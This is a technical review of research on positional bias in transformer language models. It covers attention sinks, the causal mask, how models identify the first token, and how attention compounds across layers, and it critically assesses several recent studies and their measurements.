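The shares are valid only if the two sources contribute additively and removing the mask leaves the residual-stream part unchanged, which is doubtful. Without the mask, the first token attends to the whole text, so its vector no longer depends on its embedding alone. Removing the mask therefore also alters the residual-stream part, which is supposed to supply the remainder. For the 6th to 12th queries, removing the mask slightly increased ΔR² in Llama (from 0.080 to 0.090) and Mistral (from 0.070 to 0.078), which would make the mask's share negative.

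Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions of the mask and the rotation are only approximately additive. As an indirect check, they report that removing the rotation and scrambling its frequencies had nearly the same effect in every model. In Qwen, however, one multiplied ΔR² by 3.24 and the other by 2.42. Both interventions also leave the mask in place, so they can't show how its contribution combines with the rotation's.

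### Scores or weights

Another problem is that the denominator cannot affect scores in its own layer, because the softmax is applied after the scores are computed. Yet the paper defines its regression on the scores, and its list of limitations also says that it measures scores. If it does, removing the mask should not change the scores in the first layer, which come only from the token embeddings and the rotation, so the ratio of ΔR² without the mask to ΔR² with it should be exactly 1 there.

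The published ratios are much lower, at 0.15 to 0.30 in all of Qwen's layers, 0.50 to 0.70 in all of Llama's, and about 0.5 in Mistral's first layer. The regression therefore probably used weights, unless the two runs differed in some other way. If it used scores, the mask could influence them only in deeper layers, through the residual stream, and the two sources would not be separate.

The ratios by layer also conflict with the averages in the table above. The ratio of overall averages must lie between the lowest and highest layer ratios, but it is 0.35 in Llama, 0.09 in Qwen and 0.12 in Mistral, below the range given for any layer. The division into 62, 80 and 49 percent depends on these measurements, so it is a rough indication at best. The denominator effect doesn't depend on them, because it follows from the algebra.

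Interventions on the first token partly support the second source. With the mask removed in Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the marker's embedding with that of a random token lowered ΔR² for the first five queries by 40 percent, from 0.115 to 0.068. Ruscio and colleagues did not identify the source of the remaining 60 percent. Replacing the first token's vector with an average from the middle of the text lowered ΔR² by 22 percent when done in layer 11 alone, but raised it by 28 percent when done in every layer. They suggest that the replacement vectors, which differ between texts, introduced new variation.

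The heads that attend most to the first token do not seem to be the main carriers of the signal. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the 52 strongest of them reduced mean ΔR² by 8 percent, compared with 17 percent for 52 random heads.

### Why heads attend to the first token

Many rotary heads give the first token a large share of their attention, whatever that token is. Xiao and colleagues described these attention sinks in 2023 while adapting language models to continuous streams of text. Such a model has to discard old tokens to save memory, and theirs kept its quality by retaining the first few. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the first token sometimes receives 20 to 50 percent of the attention, even when it is a marker with no meaning. The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to distribute all of its attention even when no token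 is relevant.

According to *BOS Summary* (2026), later studies traced sinks to extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, and argued that a sink acts as a "no-op" that limits how much information tokens exchange. These accounts are compatible, since the large values could be how a model creates a place for unused attention.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes the sink's position at the first token to the causal mask, which lets every later token attend to the first one but prevents the first token from attending to any later one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that sinks also form in diffusion language models, which attend in both directions, but that these sinks move during generation and often fall on blank spaces or placeholder tokens. The softmax can therefore explain why a sink forms, and the causal mask can explain why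 it stays at the first token.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, work out how a model recognises the first token without relying on a special marker. The process takes two layers in Llama-3.1-8B:

1. In the first attention layer, the first token's output is its own value vector. Every other token gets a weighted average of several value vectors, which partly cancel, so its output is shorter.
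2. The feed-forward layers detect the difference and turn the first token's vector into a very long one that points in nearly the same direction in every text.
3. Heads in later layers learn queries that match this direction.

A simple model shows the size of the difference in step 1. Suppose all value vectors have length 1 and share one component that makes up a fraction c of their squared length. With attention weights p₁, p₂, …, the expected squared length of the output is c + (1 − c)(p₁² + p₂² + …). For the first token this is always 1. If c is 0.4 and a later token attends equally to ten tokens, the expected squared length is 0.46, which gives a length of about 0.68. In Llama-3.1-8B without its start marker, the measured length fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the 65th. Chi and colleagues had found the same kind of signal in untrained NoPE models.

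In experiments by Siquan Li and colleagues, which Peng and colleagues cite, preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens was enough to create a sink there. Increasing the variance of a token's attention output also created a sink, but merely making the token's vector longer did not.

The mask makes the first token easy to recognise, but sinks also need training to form. In a 1-billion-parameter model that Peng and colleagues trained with a start marker, 36 percent of heads gave the first token a weight above 0.3 after 20 billion tokens, and 77 percent did so after 100 billion.

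Whether sinks help the model is less clear. Peng and colleagues kept the first token in separate coordinates from the other tokens, which encouraged sinks. At three learning rates, these models averaged 54.6 to 55.9 percent on six language tests, compared with 52.3 to 54.0 percent for ordinary models. They conclude that early sinks are beneficial. However, models with gated attention, in which a head can scale down its own output, scored 54.6 to 56.0 percent with almost no sinks. Of the three ordinary models, the one with the fewest sinks scored highest. These results fit the view that heads need some way to do nothing, and that a sink is one such way.

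Heads that attend to a sink can still pass on information. Qwen has no start marker, so its first token is an ordinary word. Ruscio and colleagues gave it 300 prompts that differed only in that word and examined the output of heads that attend to it. In two heads of layer 5, the word's identity explained 91 and 86 percent of the variance along the output's main direction. In Llama and Mistral, the corresponding heads pass on a nearly constant signal, because their first token is always the same start marker.

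### Moving or replacing the start marker

Ruscio and colleagues argue that attention sinks follow a token rather than a position. When they moved the start marker eight places into the text, the head that attended to it most gave it an average weight of 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral. When they replaced the marker with a random uncommon token, the highest weight on the first position in Llama was below 0.05.

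Peng and colleagues removed the marker and counted the heads that gave the first remaining token a weight above 0.3. The table gives the percentage of heads that did so.

| Model | With marker | Without marker | Without marker, from the third layer on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90 | 79 | 91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96 | 90 | 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94 | 89 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B | 87 | 2 | 2 |

In Llama, removing the marker weakened sinks only in the first two layers. This conflicts with Ruscio and colleagues' report that sinks nearly disappeared in the smallest of these models. They don't say which layer their figure comes from, and the two results might be compatible if they measured the first layers. When they moved the marker, the first position still received a weight of 0.59 even though it held an ordinary token, which also supports Peng and colleagues. Overall, the evidence suggests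 that Llama can form a sink from either the marker's embedding or the first token's position.

Mistral depends almost entirely on the marker. Ruscio and colleagues' replacement test adds little here, because they report a weight of less than 0.40 for the random token and only 0.27 for the usual marker. Peng and colleagues suggest that Mistral was trained with a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens, so the first token was often outside the window. This may not be the whole reason, since *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* notes that an earlier study found sinks on the first token of a text even in models with sliding windows.

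### How weights multiply over two layers

A head can also favour early tokens indirectly, by attending to tokens whose representations already contain information from them. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias*, Wu, Wang and colleagues analyse an attention-only network with one head per layer. Its output at each position is a weighted combination of the original inputs, with weights given by the product of the layers' attention matrices.

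Take the text "the cat sat" and let every token divide its attention equally among the tokens it can see. After one layer, the vector at "cat" is half "the" and half "cat", and the vector at "sat" is one third of each word. In the second layer, "sat" averages the three new vectors. The share of "the" in the result is

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.61

We now add a distance penalty, like ALiBi's, that halves a token's weight with each step back. The table shows each input word's share of the final vector at "sat".

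| | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, one layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Equal weights, two layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Halving, one layer | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Halving, two layers | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Halving, three layers | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

In the last three lines, every layer gives the most weight to the nearest token, yet by the third layer the first word has the largest share because earlier words have more routes to the final position. Over two layers, information can go from "the" to "sat" by moving in the first layer, moving in the second, or stopping at "cat" on the way. That makes three routes, compared with two from "cat" and one from "sat" itself.

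In general, a token x places back has (t + x)! / (t! x!) routes through t + 1 layers. With a penalty of slope m, each route multiplies the weight by e^(−mx) in total, however the distance is divided among the layers. Wu and colleagues show that the combined weight is proportional to the product of these two quantities, up to constant factors, and that this product peaks at about

x = t / (e^m − 1)

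For the halving penalty, e^m is 2, so the peak is one place back after two layers and two places back after three, as in the table. In a 30-layer network with an ALiBi slope of 1/2 in every head, the peak would be about 45 tokens back, or about 7,400 with a slope of 1/256. These are estimates, because the unspecified constants can shift the peak.

As the number of layers grows without limit, the first token's share approaches 1. The proof assumes the learned matrices are bounded, which keeps any visible token's attention weight from falling to zero. A sliding window slows this convergence but doesn't stop it. Rotary heads that use only slow frequencies have a weaker decay with distance than ALiBi's penalty, so depth outweighs it more easily.

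They connect this result with attention sinks, and *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) goes further, calling the multiplication of attention weights across layers the true origin of sinks. It derives a formula for evenly spread attention in long texts. With two layers, a token 1 percent of the way into the text has 4.6 times the average influence on the last token, and a token halfway through has 0.69 times the average. But a sink is a large attention weight within a single layer. In the example with equal weights, no head gives "the" more attention than any other visible word, yet "the" receives 61 percent of the total influence. The multiplication may encourage training to form sinks, but it does not produce them by itself.

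### Experiments on small networks

Wu and colleagues used a retrieval task to test the effect of depth. Each input listed eight labeled items and ended with a new item, whose label the network had to find from a matching item in the list. In training, the match was equally likely to be at any position. In testing, they put identical items at two positions, such as first and last, and compared accuracy when the correct label was at one or the other, to separate the effect of position from that of content.

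Averaged over five runs, deeper networks favoured earlier positions more strongly, with or without a positional encoding. Both RoPE and an ALiBi-style penalty weakened this bias, the penalty much more than RoPE. The networks were tiny and had no feed-forward layers between their attention layers, so the experiment supports the direction of the effects the theory predicts but doesn't estimate their size in a full language model.

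In a second experiment, the training data always put the match first or last. Two-layer networks with RoPE or sine and cosine vectors learned to favour both ends and did worse in the middle. Those with only the causal mask learned to favour the beginning but not the end. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence against Kazemnejad and colleagues' suggestion that the mask can imitate a positional encoding. I think the experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion. Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction uses a start token, which these inputs lacked, and training may not find the construction even with one.

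### Attention and influence on the output

Large language models use much of their input, so depth does not pull everything toward the first token. One reason is that the residual connection, which Wu and colleagues' theorem leaves out, lets each token keep much of its own content.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes the residual connection by treating each layer as a mixture. A share λ of the new vector comes from attention, and the rest is the old vector. If λ is 0.3 in the example with equal weights, the shares at "sat" after two layers are 0.195 for "the", 0.165 for "cat" and 0.64 for "sat". The last word now has the most influence, but the first still has more than the middle one, so influence forms a lopsided U shape across the positions.

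They compared this model with ten trained language models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, five with ALiBi and five with rotary encoding (one of which uses it in only some layers). To measure influence, they calculated how much a small change in each input embedding would alter the probability of the predicted next token, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. The measured influence was often highest at the beginning and end of the text.

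The difference between predicted and measured influence is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if all the influence is at the wrong end. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, the difference averaged 0.62 for the attention-only calculation and 0.09 with residual connections. A fixed λ of one half gave 0.60, hardly better than attention alone, so the improvement depends on measuring λ in each layer of each model. For the ALiBi models, the calculation used only the mask, the slopes and the measured λ, without content scores, so these alone account for most of the average pattern. The rotary calculation is weaker evidence about architecture, because it used the models' actual attention weights and value vectors.

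Herasimchyk and colleagues also prove that residual connections do not always prevent the collapse onto the first token. With the same λ in every layer, the collapse still happens if the network is deep enough. Residual connections prevent it only if the values of λ over infinitely many layers have a finite sum. Real models have a few dozen layers, so this limit has little direct bearing on them. The researchers also strengthened or weakened the attention output in six trained models. In all 24 comparisons, the balance between early and recent tokens shifted in the predicted direction.

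A token's attention weight and its influence can therefore differ, as *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) also notes. Influence also depends on the length of the token's value vector and on indirect routes. An early word can receive little direct attention and still have influence because the vectors of later words contain information from it. Similarly, a high diagonal average shows where a previous-token head attends, but the vector it copies may already contain information from much further back.
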